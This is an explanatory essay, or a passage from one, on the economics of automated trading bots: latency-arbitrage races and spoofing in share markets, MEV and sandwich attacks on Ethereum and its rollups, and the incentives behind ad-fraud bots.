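The main estimate may be too low because it leaves out the longer gaps, which include slower firms that were probably still racing each other.

Race profits came to about £60 million a year in Britain. Applying the same rate to share trading worldwide gives about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The worldwide estimate is much weaker than the London figures because it assumes that other countries' markets work as London's did in 2015. American shares, for example, trade on many more exchanges, which gives firms more price gaps to race for. The estimate also leaves out futures, bonds and currencies.

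Newer data have not settled how much has changed. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) notes that public feeds still contain only the winners, so they understate the competition. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) found orders for futures in Chicago arriving within microseconds of each other, and treats races as the leading explanation. Confirming this would take the kind of data Aquilina and colleagues had.

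Latency arbitrage has a far lower external-cost ratio than email spam. Snipers gain roughly what market makers lose and pass on to investors, so the ratio is close to 1, while estimates for spam ran from about 30 to 100. The ratio for latency arbitrage is somewhat higher if wider spreads also discourage useful trades. Some of the losers are racers themselves, since the six fastest firms took about a third of the volume in races from each other. Most of the social loss probably comes from spending on equipment, because snipers' profits are a transfer from other traders.

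### Evidence that fast traders help

Replacing human market makers with programs made trading cheaper. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a 2011 study by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, who found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. In 2003, the New York Stock Exchange began publishing quotes automatically for some shares before others, which let them compare the two groups. A program that updates its quotes quickly also brings news into prices sooner, which is an external benefit.

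Aquilina and colleagues accept that automation has brought clear benefits. But they note that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when programs were replacing people and firms were not yet competing over microseconds. The early savings are therefore weak evidence that the later race was useful.

In *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) distinguish programs that post offers from programs that accept other traders' offers. They trained a model on 2009 Nasdaq records that identify high-frequency traders, then used it to estimate both kinds of activity for 8,314 American stocks from 2010 to 2023. An increase of one standard deviation in posting was associated with 28% lower spreads, and the same increase in accepting with 38% higher spreads. Posting was also associated with 9% more information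 reaching prices before earnings announcements, and accepting with 18% less. The link between posting and lower spreads grew stronger during the Covid-19 market turmoil, which is evidence against the common worry that automated market makers withdraw in a crisis.

Firms choose which stocks to trade, so these figures may partly reflect their choices, and accepting an offer isn't always sniping. Ibikunle and colleagues advise against reading the figures as precise causal effects. But they also report that before 2020, firms were accepting more offers while their posting of offers hardly grew. If accepting offers does raise costs for others, the more harmful activity grew faster.

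The London data suggest why. Based on prices ten seconds after each trade, firms that posted offers earned about 0.2 basis points on trades outside races and lost 1.8 on trades in races, for an overall loss of about 0.2. Snipers gained an average of 1.7 basis points on their trades in races. Posting looks slightly profitable when prices are measured sooner after the trade, and many who post are probably investors who want the shares anyway and post to avoid paying the spread. Still, a program that could choose between the two had a clear incentive to snipe.

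### Rain on the microwave links

Automation and a speed advantage usually come together, so it is hard to tell which one affects spreads. Heavy rain or snow anywhere between Chicago and New York separates the two, because it disrupts the microwave links and the firms that use them switch automatically to cable. All the trading programs keep running, but the fastest firms lose a lead of about two milliseconds.

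Shkilko and Sokolov (2020) found that spreads narrowed in bad weather, when they should have widened if that lead helped investors. In 2011 and 2012, when only a few firms had microwave access, trading costs fell by up to 5.2% during heavy rain or snow. Adverse selection, meaning market makers' losses from trading with someone better informed, fell by up to 6.7%. An earlier draft, from 2016, used 15-minute readings from 83 weather stations and the 100 most heavily traded exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares). To check that gloomy weather wasn't simply affecting traders' moods, Shkilko and Sokolov repeated the analysis using only weather in Ohio, which all the links cross and where few financial firms work, and the results held.

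The advantage then disappeared because, around the start of 2013, one microwave company stopped selling exclusive capacity and began selling the latest prices to anyone for a small fee. Competitors soon followed. After that, rain no longer affected trading costs. In the large sample, spreads and volatility fell and trading volume rose, even though information was crossing the country as fast as before.

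This is good evidence that a gap in speed between traders raised costs, at least for funds whose prices depend on Chicago. It doesn't mean that fast equipment is always harmful, and Shkilko and Sokolov mention a Swedish study in which liquidity improved when market makers were the main buyers of faster connections. The effect of speed apparently depends on whether the fastest firms use it to protect their own quotes or to trade against other firms' quotes.

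### The firms that disappeared and the firms that survived

High-frequency trading became less profitable after its early years. Rosenblatt Securities, a broker, estimated that high-frequency traders earned about $5 billion from American stocks in 2009 and about $1 billion in 2012. The annual profit of Getco, one of the largest automated market makers, fell by about 90% in 2012. More recently, *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) found a similar decline on cryptocurrency exchanges. For arbitrage that takes several trades in sequence, the profit per sequence fell while firms got faster. On Binance, the most common delay between the first two trades shrank from 70–80 milliseconds to under 10.

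Knight Capital, another large American market maker, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. It had updated its trading software but missed one of eight servers, where an obsolete function started up again. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the system sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight survived the week only because investors put in $400 million, and it merged with Getco the following year. In 2017 another trading firm, Virtu, bought the combined company.

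Knight's business was mainly useful, and its failure is weak evidence about whether market making is profitable. Knight failed the survival condition because one loss was larger than its reserves. Automation makes such a loss more likely, because a program can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone stops it. Selection in this market has therefore favored firms with careful controls and a lot of capital, which help honest and dishonest firms alike.

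In the London data, six firms accounted for over 80% of both race wins and losses. Four were mostly snipers. They won 54% of the races and took about five times as much liquidity in races as they provided. The other two provided more liquidity than they took and made 61% of the successful cancellations. All six needed much the same equipment, so competition on speed sustained both kinds of firm.

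The largest surviving firms have also expanded well beyond these races. Jane Street, a New York firm that trades funds, options and bonds around the world, had about $20.5 billion of net trading revenue in 2024. That is roughly four times the estimated total at stake in share-trading races worldwide, so most of it must have come from elsewhere. The industry's largest current dispute over manipulation concerns one of the firm's strategies.

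### Spoofing and the Jane Street case

Spoofing, unlike sniping, is illegal in most markets. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply places large orders to sell, which make other traders expect the price to fall. When they lower their prices, the spoofer buys and cancels the large orders before anyone can accept them. The spoofer profits directly from misleading people, and the false orders make the order book less useful to everyone who reads it.

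In 2011 the American trader Michael Coscia made about $1.4 million in ten weeks with a spoofing program. He gave up the money and paid at least as much again in penalties. In 2015 he became the first person convicted under a 2010 US law against the practice, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

Exchanges record canceled orders, which makes spoofing easier to trace than most frauds. But honest market makers also cancel most of their orders, so prosecutors have to show intent. In Coscia's case, the programmer testified that Coscia had asked him for decoy orders. If a program discovered the same tactic by trial and error, prosecutors would have no such request to use as evidence.

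In July 2025 India's market regulator, SEBI, barred Jane Street from the Indian securities market and seized about $570 million of what it called unlawful gains. It alleged that on certain days the firm bought bank shares and futures in the morning, which pushed up Bank Nifty, an index of Indian banks. SEBI said the firm was also using options to place a much larger bet that the index would fall, and that it later sold the shares. By SEBI's account, on January 17, 2024 the firm made about $88 million on the options and lost about $7 million on the shares and futures, so a program judged only by its share trading would have looked like a failure.

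Jane Street says it was doing ordinary arbitrage between the options and the shares. SEBI let the firm return to the market later that month, after it deposited the disputed money, and the firm appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal. In September 2026 its lawyers told the tribunal that earlier reviews by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). The firm wants order logs and details of who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI says the firm has enough material and should explain its trading (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026). On October 21, 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on the request for records, which will not settle whether the trading was manipulation (Business Standard,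 *Jane Street appeal*, 2026).

In September 2026 SEBI also acted against two related Indian entities over a similar pattern in smaller, less heavily traded stocks. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) describes alternating futures trades that distorted prices so that options orders would be profitable. If the allegations are right, the strategy doesn't require a giant firm's technology, and others could copy it cheaply.

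### Batch auctions, speed bumps and the sale of speed

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed in 2015 that exchanges replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fill them all at a single price. A lead of 5 microseconds would then matter only if the news arrived in the last 5 microseconds of the interval, which make up 0.005% of it. In the earlier example, the market maker would nearly always have time to cancel its £10.01 offer. Even if it didn't, the snipers would have to outbid each other, which would push the price toward £10.05. Firms would still benefit from automation, but buying another microsecond would rarely be worth it.

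A speed bump, which briefly delays incoming orders, is a smaller change. The American exchange IEX delays them by 350 microseconds so that it has time to update certain orders whose prices follow the wider market. An asymmetric speed bump delays only orders that would accept a standing offer, so that market makers have time to cancel. In 2020 the SEC rejected the exchange EDGA's plan for an asymmetric speed bump, ruling that EDGA had not shown that the delay would treat traders fairly.

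Fast traders do respond to such rules. Ibikunle and colleagues' measures of high-frequency trading fell after the NYSE Amex exchange introduced a speed bump in 2017 and rose after Nasdaq upgraded its data feed in 2011. The effect of a delay on the whole market is less clear. *How Much Screening Buys a Second* (2026) cites a model by Brolley and Cimon in which a delay on one exchange concentrates informed traders on its faster rival. Spreads could then narrow on the delayed exchange partly at the expense of investors on the faster one.

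Big exchanges have shown little interest in batch auctions, and Taiwan's stock exchange switched in 2020 from auctions every few seconds to continuous trading. In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) suggest that big exchanges lack interest because they profit from selling speed. Competition has driven the average American trading fee down to about $0.0001 per share for each side of a trade. But only Nasdaq can rent out space beside Nasdaq's computers, so it can charge far more for speed. Budish, Lee and Shim estimate that the three main American exchange groups earned $675 million to $790 million in 2015 from fast data feeds and space near their servers. Assuming growth of 10% a year, that would be $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion in 2022.

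The same growth rate gives about $1 billion for 2018. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that race profits on those exchanges were about $2.7 billion that year, so the exchanges may have collected roughly a third as much as the race profits, though market makers also pay for speed to protect themselves. This part of the spending is mostly a transfer to the exchanges' shareholders. It is less wasteful than spending on a redundant cable, but it gives the exchanges a reason to keep the race going.

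In the model, a single exchange that switched to batch auctions would attract traders and could charge them more. If its rivals copied it, competition would drive its fees back down, and none of them could sell speed anymore. Each exchange therefore does better if nobody switches. Budish has a stake in this argument because he also helped write the original proposal and produce the London measurements. But the model fits what the large exchanges have done, and the study of rain supports a similar view of speed advantages with different data.

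Budish, Lee and Shim think a regulator could break the deadlock without forcing every exchange to change. It could give the first exchange to switch a short period of protection from imitators, or reduce the cost and risk of opening a new exchange. Their rough calculations suggest the incentive could be very small compared with the sums at stake.

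## Bots that profit from the order of blockchain transactions

A blockchain stores transactions in batches called blocks, and every computer that keeps a copy of the ledger processes them in the same order. Ethereum, the blockchain where researchers have most closely studied bots that profit from transaction order, adds a block every 12 seconds. Its transactions can move money or run smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain. Each transaction uses gas, Ethereum's unit of computing work. The sender pays for the gas in Ethereum's currency, ether (ETH), even if the transaction fails.

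By default, a new transaction waits in a public queue called the mempool, where anyone can read it before it takes effect. A bot that watches the mempool can therefore see other traders' orders in advance, unlike high-frequency traders, who race to react to the same news. Whoever assembles a block may put its transactions in any order. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order.

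Searchers run the bots that look for this profit. Builders collect transactions from searchers and ordinary users, arrange them into a full block and offer a payment to have it published. Validators, who have locked up ETH as a security deposit, take turns publishing blocks and usually pick the block with the highest payment.

### Arbitrage, liquidation and the sandwich attack

On a decentralized exchange, people trade with a smart contract instead of with each other. The contract holds a pool of two currencies, which investors called liquidity providers have deposited in return for fees. In a common design, the product of the two amounts must stay constant, so each purchase of a currency raises its price.

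Arbitrage bots profit from price differences. If a large purchase makes a token expensive in one pool, a bot buys the token elsewhere and sells it into that pool until the prices match, so the next buyer doesn't overpay. When the wider market moves first, liquidity providers bear much of the cost, because their pool keeps trading at an out-of-date price. MEV-X's *The Origins of MEV* (2026) traced the origins of 2,526 arbitrage opportunities on Polygon, a cheaper blockchain, by replaying blocks with and without earlier transactions. In 96.7% of cases, a single transaction had created the opportunity. Most of these bots therefore seem to be correcting a price that someone has just disturbed, though MEV-X runs such bots itself and has an interest in describing them that way.

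Liquidation bots enforce loans. Suppose someone borrows $700 against ETH worth $1,000, and the ETH's value falls to $800. The lending contract may then let anyone repay part of the loan and take some of the ETH at a discount. A bot might repay $350 and receive ETH worth $370. The borrower loses $20, but lenders need someone to repay the debt before the ETH is worth less than the loan.

A sandwich attack provides no such service. A bot finds a large purchase in the mempool, buys the same token just before it and sells just after it. Suppose a pool holds 100 ETH and 100,000 tokens, and a user is about to spend 10 ETH. Ignoring fees, the attack runs as follows.

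| Step | ETH in the pool | Tokens in the pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot spends 5 ETH | 105 | 95,238 | Bot gets 4,762 tokens |
| User spends 10 ETH | 115 | 86,957 | User gets 8,282 tokens |
| Bot sells its tokens | 109.03 | 91,718 | Bot gets 5.97 ETH |

Without the bot, the user would have received 9,091 tokens, so the user loses 809 tokens, or about 9%, and the bot gains 0.97 ETH. Users can protect themselves by setting a minimum amount to accept. A minimum of 8,700 tokens would have made this trade fail and left the bot holding unwanted tokens. But a bot can read the minimum in the mempool and keep its own purchase small enough for the user's trade to go through. A very tight limit also makes trades fail when the price moves for ordinary reasons.

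The bot seldom keeps most of the gain. Mizrach and Yoshida (2025), in *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Reordering*, describe a May 2025 attack that caused a buyer spending 0.83 ETH on a token called RATO to receive about 6% less of it. The bot made $128 from its trades, paid $124 in fees, mostly to the builder, and kept about $4.

### From fee wars to private auctions

Philip Daian and colleagues described the early competition between these bots in *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), the paper that gave MEV its name. When several bots found the same opportunity, each kept replacing its transaction with one that offered a higher fee, trying to come first in the next block. Only one could win, but the losers' transactions often entered the block too, where they failed and still incurred a fee.

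Suppose five bots compete for an opportunity worth $100. The winner bids $95, and the other four pay $2 each for transactions that fail, so together the bots spend $103, more than the opportunity is worth. In the high-frequency trading race, much of this kind of spending went on cables and chips. Here the $95 is a transfer to whoever publishes the block, and the waste is mainly the space that failed transactions take up. Other users must then pay more to get into the block.

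From 2021, Flashbots, a company that develops MEV software, and others moved the bidding into private auctions. Searchers now send their bids directly to builders, who simulate the transactions and discard the losing ones before they reach the blockchain. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues, 2025) found that 95.8% of the transactions in which Ethereum arbitrage bots contacted an exchange ended in a trade. Private auctions thus removed most of the failed transactions. They did not discourage sandwich attacks, because a builder who includes a profitable sandwich can offer the validator more than one who refuses it.

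The auctions also favored large builders. A builder that works with the best searchers can make higher offers, so it wins more blocks, which attracts more searchers. Mizrach and Yoshida found that three builders produced 86% of all Ethereum blocks between January 2024 and April 2025. The leading builders have changed somewhat since then, but a single builder, Titan, produced 48% of blocks between November 2025 and April 2026 (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026, *No Place to Hide*).

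### Who ends up with the money

Searchers' earnings are best documented for arbitrage between decentralized exchanges and ordinary cryptocurrency exchanges such as Binance. In *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified 7.2 million such trades by 19 large searchers from August 2023 to March 2025. They estimated that the trades brought in $233.8 million, 73% of which went to three searchers.

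Only the blockchain half of each trade is public. Wu and colleagues estimated the other half from Binance prices, assuming that each searcher completed its trades when they were typically most profitable, so the estimates of revenue and profit are upper bounds. The payments to builders are public.

| Searcher | Revenue | Paid to builders | Kept | Share paid away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | $71.4 million | $47.1 million | $24.3 million | 66% |
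| SCP | $71.1 million | $57.4 million | $13.7 million | 81% |
| "Kayle" (a label, as the owner is unknown) | $28.3 million | $16.0 million | $12.3 million | 57% |
| The other 16 together | $63 million | $23 million | $40 million | 37% |

The smaller searchers had much higher profit margins, but they were the ones that disappeared. Before October 2024, 23 searchers accounted for nearly all of this trading. By early 2025 only 11 were left, and the top three had 90% of the volume. If selection had favored the highest profit margins, the smaller searchers should have outlasted the larger ones.

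The three leaders each had a close tie to a builder. SCP belongs to the same business as the builder beaverbuild, Wintermute belongs to the same one as rsync, and Kayle appears to have had an exclusive arrangement with Titan. Payments to builders are a cost for an independent searcher, but most of what SCP paid stayed within its own business. Beaverbuild earned about $67 million over the period, roughly six times what SCP earned on the trades that beaverbuild included. Judged by its trading alone, SCP would have looked like a business with thin margins. A guaranteed route into the next block was apparently worth more than a good margin on each trade, and a small searcher has no obvious way to get one.

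Builders in turn pass most of their income on to validators. According to Wu and colleagues, beaverbuild, rsync and Titan paid validators about $826 million in these 19 months and kept about $169 million. Those sums include ordinary users' fees as well as MEV. Competition between searchers and between builders has thus moved most of the rent to validators, whose deposits help secure the network. Ethereum's developers have considered a proposal, EIP-7732, to write the separation between builders and validators into the network's rules, but had not adopted it by September 2026, when Mizrach and Yoshida revised their paper. The proposal would change how the parties trade more than it would change the profit from reordering.

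### Why sandwich attacks became less profitable

Sandwich attacks on Ethereum earned much less in early 2026 than in late 2024. The figures below come from EigenPhi, a company that tracks MEV. Mizrach and Yoshida report the figures for October 2024. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, an article on Flashbots' forum, reports the later figures, corrected for three errors it found in EigenPhi's data.

| | October 2024 | 30 days in early 2026 |
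|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 125,000 | about 62,000 |
| Fees paid by the bots | $7.9 million | $1.4 million |
| Bots' profit after fees | $337,000 | about $50,000 |
| Profit per attack | $2.70 | about $0.80 |

So even before the fall, an attack earned its bot only about $3. Heimbach and colleagues counted 1.79 million sandwich attacks on publicly queued trades between July 2023 and June 2026, and a single bot carried out 55% of them.

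Competition explains why the bots make so little profit per attack. In October 2024 they paid out about 96% of what they took, which is close to complete rent dissipation. But fiercer bidding doesn't explain why their income from sandwich attacks fell, because it would have moved money from bots to builders, and the builders' income from these attacks fell by about as much. The fall in Ethereum's gas fees over this period doesn't explain it either, because lower fees should have made more small trades worth attacking.

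Some trading moved to cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum. Solmaz and colleagues report that these networks handled 47% of Ethereum's decentralized trading in early 2025, up from 35% a year earlier. Most of them have no public queue, and Gogol, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *How to Serve Your Sandwich?*, found that sandwiches there are rare and typically lose money. They also found that simple detection methods greatly overstate the number of attacks, because most of the patterns they flag are coincidences. The move to these networks probably accounts for part of the decline, but trading on Ethereum itself did not fall by anything like 80%.

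The best explanation is private order routing, in which a user's wallet sends a trade directly to builders and bypasses the public mempool. In mid-2023, about 60% of trades on Ethereum's decentralized exchanges passed through the mempool, according to Heimbach and colleagues. By mid-2026, fewer than 20% did. The Flashbots article gives similar figures for March 2026: 85% of trades and 95% of trading volume went through private channels. The average public trade was therefore less than a third the size of the average private one, so private routing would reduce both the number of attacks and the profit from each. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) reports that users became more likely to switch to private routing the more often bots had attacked them.

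This evidence is weaker than the evidence from rain interrupting traders' microwave links, because users moved gradually and other things changed at the same time. But the mechanism is simple, since an ordinary sandwich bot has to read a trade before it can attack it.

Private routing also exposes some information about trades. Some services show users' trades to searchers, who bid for the right to place an arbitrage immediately afterwards, and the user gets part of the payment. The services forbid sandwiches, but Heimbach and colleagues found 30,607 sandwiches of trades that had never entered the public queue. About 63% of the victims' trades had appeared in at least one of these services. Two of the services conceal different details, so a bot that compares both feeds can work out which trades are real and learn more about them than either feed reveals. Seven bots carried out the attacks,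 and similarities in their code and funding suggest that they had the same owner, who replaced one with the next and used different services over time.

Those seven bots earned about $255,000 after fees in three years, less than public sandwiches earned in October 2024 alone. *Sandwiched and Silent* counts private attacks differently and puts attackers' profits at $294,000 in the last two months of 2024, which is still small compared with what public sandwiches had earned earlier.

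Sandwich attacks are a much worse problem on Solana, a faster blockchain that sends trades directly to upcoming validators. Heimbach and colleagues counted 28 million of them there by 8,631 bots, which kept $345 million over three years. Fees took only 10% of the bots' gross profit, compared with 59% for the private attacks on Ethereum. A change of rules helped. Attacks peaked at about 125,000 a day just before Jito, which makes software for Solana validators, closed its public queue. They averaged 41,000 a day from then until January 2025, and about 21,000 after October 2025, when the last of several groups of validators had been delisted. But the bots also adapted, with more of them splitting an attack between two accounts or spreading it over several blocks, which makes it harder to detect.

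### How much users lose

The Flashbots article argues that published figures exaggerate the harm. EigenPhi's website showed sandwich bots earning $4.75 million in 30 days, and three attacks accounted for 99% of that. In one of them, a user spent $1.44 on an obscure token, and the website recorded a loss of $1.79 million. The token's contract takes 90% of every trade as a fee. The bot made about nothing, but the website did not account for the fee, so it credited the bot with tokens it never received and valued them at a price no one would have paid.

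Flashbots runs a private routing service and may want trading on Ethereum to look safe, but anyone can check these three cases on the public ledger. The correction covers only 30 days, so it is weak evidence of whether older totals are wrong by a similar amount. With the correction, the average loss for a user caught in a sandwich is about $22 instead of $98. Spread over all decentralized trading on Ethereum, the loss was 0.37 basis points, close to the 0.42 that Aquilina and colleagues measured for speed races in London. But sandwich losses are much less evenly spread, since most traders lose nothing and a few lose a lot.

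The external-cost ratio of a sandwich depends on whose earnings go in the denominator. A bot that keeps 80 cents while its victim loses $22 has a ratio of almost 30, within the range of the lower estimates for email spam. But the bot also pays about $22 in fees, which mostly go to builders and validators. If we count everyone who profits from the attack, the ratio is about 1, and the sandwich looks like a transfer. The higher ratio better indicates how easily a small penalty would discourage bots. A charge of one dollar per attack would have made the average sandwich in early 2026 unprofitable, at least until builders accepted lower payments to keep the attacks going.

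Mizrach and Yoshida measured a broader harm, the extra fee a user would need to pay to be sure of a place in the first quarter of a block. They first modeled each transaction's position in its block on October 1, 2024. The fee mattered, as did whether the transaction involved an exchange or an MEV bot, but the time it arrived in the public queue made no detectable difference. They put the extra fee at about $0.20 per transaction, or nearly $7.2 million for the month. Sandwich bots' choice of position accounted for only about $17,000 of this, not counting the bad prices their victims received.

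The $7.2 million is hard to interpret as a loss. Only a quarter of transactions can be in the first quarter of a block, so if everyone paid the extra $0.20, most would get nothing for it. Many users, such as someone sending money to a relative, have no reason to care about their position. The calculation also extrapolates from a small fee increase to a very large one, and it appears to treat a price per unit of gas as a number of units, which makes the dollar amount doubtful. The more reliable finding is that arriving early in the queue doesn't get a user an early place in the block.

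### Paying to fail on cheap networks

Private queues protect users from most sandwich attacks, but they have led to a different problem, in which bots repeatedly send transactions in case there is a profit to be made. Base and Optimism are rollups, cheaper networks that process transactions themselves and then post a record to Ethereum. A single operator orders the transactions, and outsiders can't read the queue, so an arbitrage bot can't watch it for a suitable trade. Instead, the bot sends a transaction that checks prices when it runs, trades if it finds a profit and otherwise stops. The bot pays a small fee either way and sends another.

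Solmaz and colleagues found that arbitrage bots used 51% of the gas on Base and 55% on Optimism in the first quarter of 2025, but paid only 23% and 17% of the fees. About 6% of the bots' transactions that contacted an exchange on Base ended in a trade, compared with 12% on Optimism. One bot on Optimism sent the same instructions more than 7 million times.

Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, explain why low fees invite this. Suppose the trades in a block create arbitrage opportunities worth r in total, and bots send S probes that land at random places in the block. Each opportunity goes to the first probe that comes after it, if there is one, so an average probe earns r/(S + 1). Anyone can start a bot, so new probes keep arriving until the average one earns no more than its cost, c:

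r/(S + 1) = c, which gives S = r/c − 1.

If the opportunities in a block are worth $1, the number of probes depends on the fee as follows.

| Cost of a probe | Probes per block | Total spent on probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 99 | $0.99 |
| 5 cents | 19 | $0.95 |
| 20 cents | 4 | $0.80 |

The bots spend everything they earn in each case, so this is again rent dissipation. But a fee twenty times higher removes 96% of the probes, and the network still collects four-fifths as much in fees. When fees are low, the bots spend their earnings on computing work that every computer on the network has to repeat.

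The evidence on profits fits this model fairly well. Pahari, Messias and Torres (2026), in *There Will Be Spam*, studied bots on Ethereum, Optimism and Base from September 2023 to July 2025. On Base, 82% of the bots were profitable when only the fees on successful trades were counted, but 28% were when the fees for failed attempts were included. Bots that relied entirely on probing for arbitrage lost about 31 ETH in total on Optimism and 28 ETH on Base. Bots that calculated some of the trade in advance earned about 1,437 ETH from arbitrage on Base.

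The survival condition implies that most of the probing bots should have disappeared. Many probably did, but the strategy persisted because replacements cost so little. For example, Solmaz and colleagues found 50 arbitrage contracts on Base with identical code. An owner who runs many copies can lose money on most of them and still profit overall, so the share of unprofitable bots may overstate the share of unprofitable owners.

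Successful probes bring prices into line, as other arbitrage does, but on Base the bots sent about 50 transactions that had no effect for every one that succeeded. Outsiders bear some of the cost of these transactions. A full historical copy of Base takes up 9 terabytes, compared with 3.5 for Ethereum, even though Base opened in 2023 and Ethereum in 2015. Wang and colleagues report that several services that index blockchain data, including Etherscan, decided to end free access to their Base data because of the cost of handling so many transactions.

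### What changed when fees rose

Base first made the problem worse by adding capacity. An Ethereum upgrade in March 2024 made rollups much cheaper to run, and Base then raised the amount of gas its blocks could hold. Wang and colleagues found that by June 2025, probing bots were using 184 times as much gas as before the upgrade, while everyone else was using 11 times as much. When Base cut its capacity target by 29% that month, probing fell by 34%, but other activity also fell by 24%, so the cut substantially affected honest users too.

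In December 2025 Base tried a minimum gas price instead, and raised it four times in the next three months. Wang and colleagues compared average daily gas use before and after each change. Prices are in gwei (billionths of an ETH).

| Start of new minimum | Price per unit of gas | Change in probing | Change in other activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 5, 2025 | 0.0002 gwei | −40% | +9% |
| December 18, 2025 | 0.0005 gwei | −55% | +19% |
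| January 23, 2026 | 0.001 gwei | +104% | −6% |
| February 3, 2026 | 0.002 gwei | +48% | −6% |
| February 20, 2026 | 0.005 gwei | −20% | −3% |

Probing rose after two of the five increases, possibly because volatile prices created more opportunities for arbitrage. In the model, a larger r can cancel the effect of a larger c. Over the whole period, however, the bots' share of gas fell from 27% to about 10%, and mostly stayed below 10% from March to June 2026. Arbitrum, another rollup, doubled its minimum price in January 2026. Over the next 90 days, probing there fell by 23%, but other activity also fell by 16%, so this is weaker evidence that the fee was responsible.

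The minimum gas price on Base adds little to an ordinary user's costs. A trade that uses 200,000 units of gas must pay at least 0.000001 ETH, or a fifth of a cent if ETH is worth $2,000. If a bot's probes each use as much gas and it fails 50 times for every success, it must earn about ten cents on each successful trade to cover its fees.

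## Ad fraud: bots paid for views that no person made

An ad-fraud bot loads or clicks on an advertisement so that the advertiser pays for a person's attention when no person is there. It is useful only to its owner, whereas a successful arbitrage bot on a blockchain at least corrects a price. Ad-fraud bots have survived for well over a decade, mostly because of how advertisers pay.

### Where the advertiser's dollar goes

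Many websites auction their advertising space while the page is loading. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) of two fraud groups, the website, or publisher, usually offers the space through a supply-side platform, which runs the auction in milliseconds. Advertisers bid through demand-side platforms, and ad networks connect publishers to the supply-side platforms. The advertiser's money passes back along this chain, and each company takes a fee. The publisher gets the rest, usually in proportion to how many times people viewed or clicked on its ads.

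Most of these fees are private. The best-known split is for search ads that appear on other companies' websites. *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* (Pearce, Dave and colleagues, 2014) reports that the search engine typically keeps 30% and passes 70% to the publisher. That publisher may itself supply ads to smaller sites.

Suppose an advertiser pays $1 for a click on a small site. The search engine keeps 30 cents, a larger publisher keeps 20 cents, and the small site gets 50 cents. If the site's owner uses a bot to click on the ad, the split is the same. The advertiser loses $1 and the fraudster earns 50 cents, so the external-cost ratio is 2, far below that of email spam. The other 50 cents goes to the search engine and the larger publisher, which may have done nothing wrong but would lose this income if they rejected the click.

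The advertiser has little chance of noticing fake views, because all it receives is a record that its ad appeared. It can count its sales, but most real people who see an ad don't buy anything either. If one real viewer in a thousand buys, 10,000 real views lead to roughly ten sales. If a tenth of the 10,000 views are fake, they lead to roughly nine, and a difference of one sale could easily be chance.

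The length of the chain makes checking harder. Pearce and colleagues note that nobody can see who earns what from a given click, and that middlemen can mix fake clicks with genuine ones from honest sites. Search engines have a partial remedy called smart pricing, which pays a publisher less per click if few of its clicks lead to sales. Suppose two sites each send 100 real visitors, ten of whom buy something, and one site adds 100 fake clicks. Its clicks are now half as likely to lead to a sale, so the search engine halves their price, and the site earns no more than the other. This works only if advertisers report their sales and fake clicks never lead to any.

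### When a platform gains from fraud

In 2006 Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said of click fraud that "there is a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen." He reasoned that advertisers would notice the bad clicks and bid less. In *Click Fraud*, Wilbur and Zhu modeled an advertising auction and found that this argument holds only if advertisers know how much fraud to expect.

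Suppose two advertisers want the same slot, which 100 real customers will click. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid for each click. If the slot is worth $100 to the runner-up, it bids $1 per click and the platform earns $100. If both advertisers know there will also be 20 fake clicks, the runner-up bids 83 cents instead. The winner pays for 120 clicks, so the platform still earns $100. Advertisers lose nothing, but honest websites earn less because they now get a share of 83 cents per click instead of a share of $1.

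Now suppose there is a 20% chance of 100 fake clicks and otherwise there are none. The average is still 20, but advertisers don't know which case they will get. An advertiser can protect itself by capping its budget at 100 clicks. If the fake clicks come, the winner's budget runs out halfway, and the loser gets the remaining customers for free. If the slot is worth the same to both advertisers, this makes winning less attractive, and bids fall to 80 cents.

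The outcome is different if the slot is worth $1,000 to one advertiser and $100 to the other. The first has so much to lose by dropping out that it sets no cap. The second would cap its budget if it won, so it can afford to bid 90 cents. The winner pays 90 cents for every click, including the fake ones.

| Fake clicks | Value of the slot to the two advertisers | Price per click | Average clicks paid for | Platform's average revenue |
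|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 and $100 | $1.00 | 100 | $100 |
| 20, known in advance | $100 and $100 | $0.83 | 120 | $100 |
| 20% chance of 100 | $100 and $100 | $0.80 | 100 | $80 |
| 20% chance of 100 | $1,000 and $100 | $0.90 | 120 | $108 |

So a platform has good reason to fight fraud where advertisers compete closely, and less reason where one advertiser values the slot far more than others do, as in searches for its brand name. These figures are revenue before the platform pays the websites, so its profit may still fall if much of the money goes to fraudulent ones.

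Asdemir, Yurtseven and Yahya (2008) are more optimistic in *An Economic Model of Click Fraud in Publisher Networks*. In their model, better filtering benefits search engines, advertisers and publishers, so search engines have an incentive to invest in it. Advertisers still can't easily tell how hard a platform is trying, because a platform that explained its filters to them would also reveal them to fraudsters. Wilbur and Zhu suggest that a neutral third party audit the filters.

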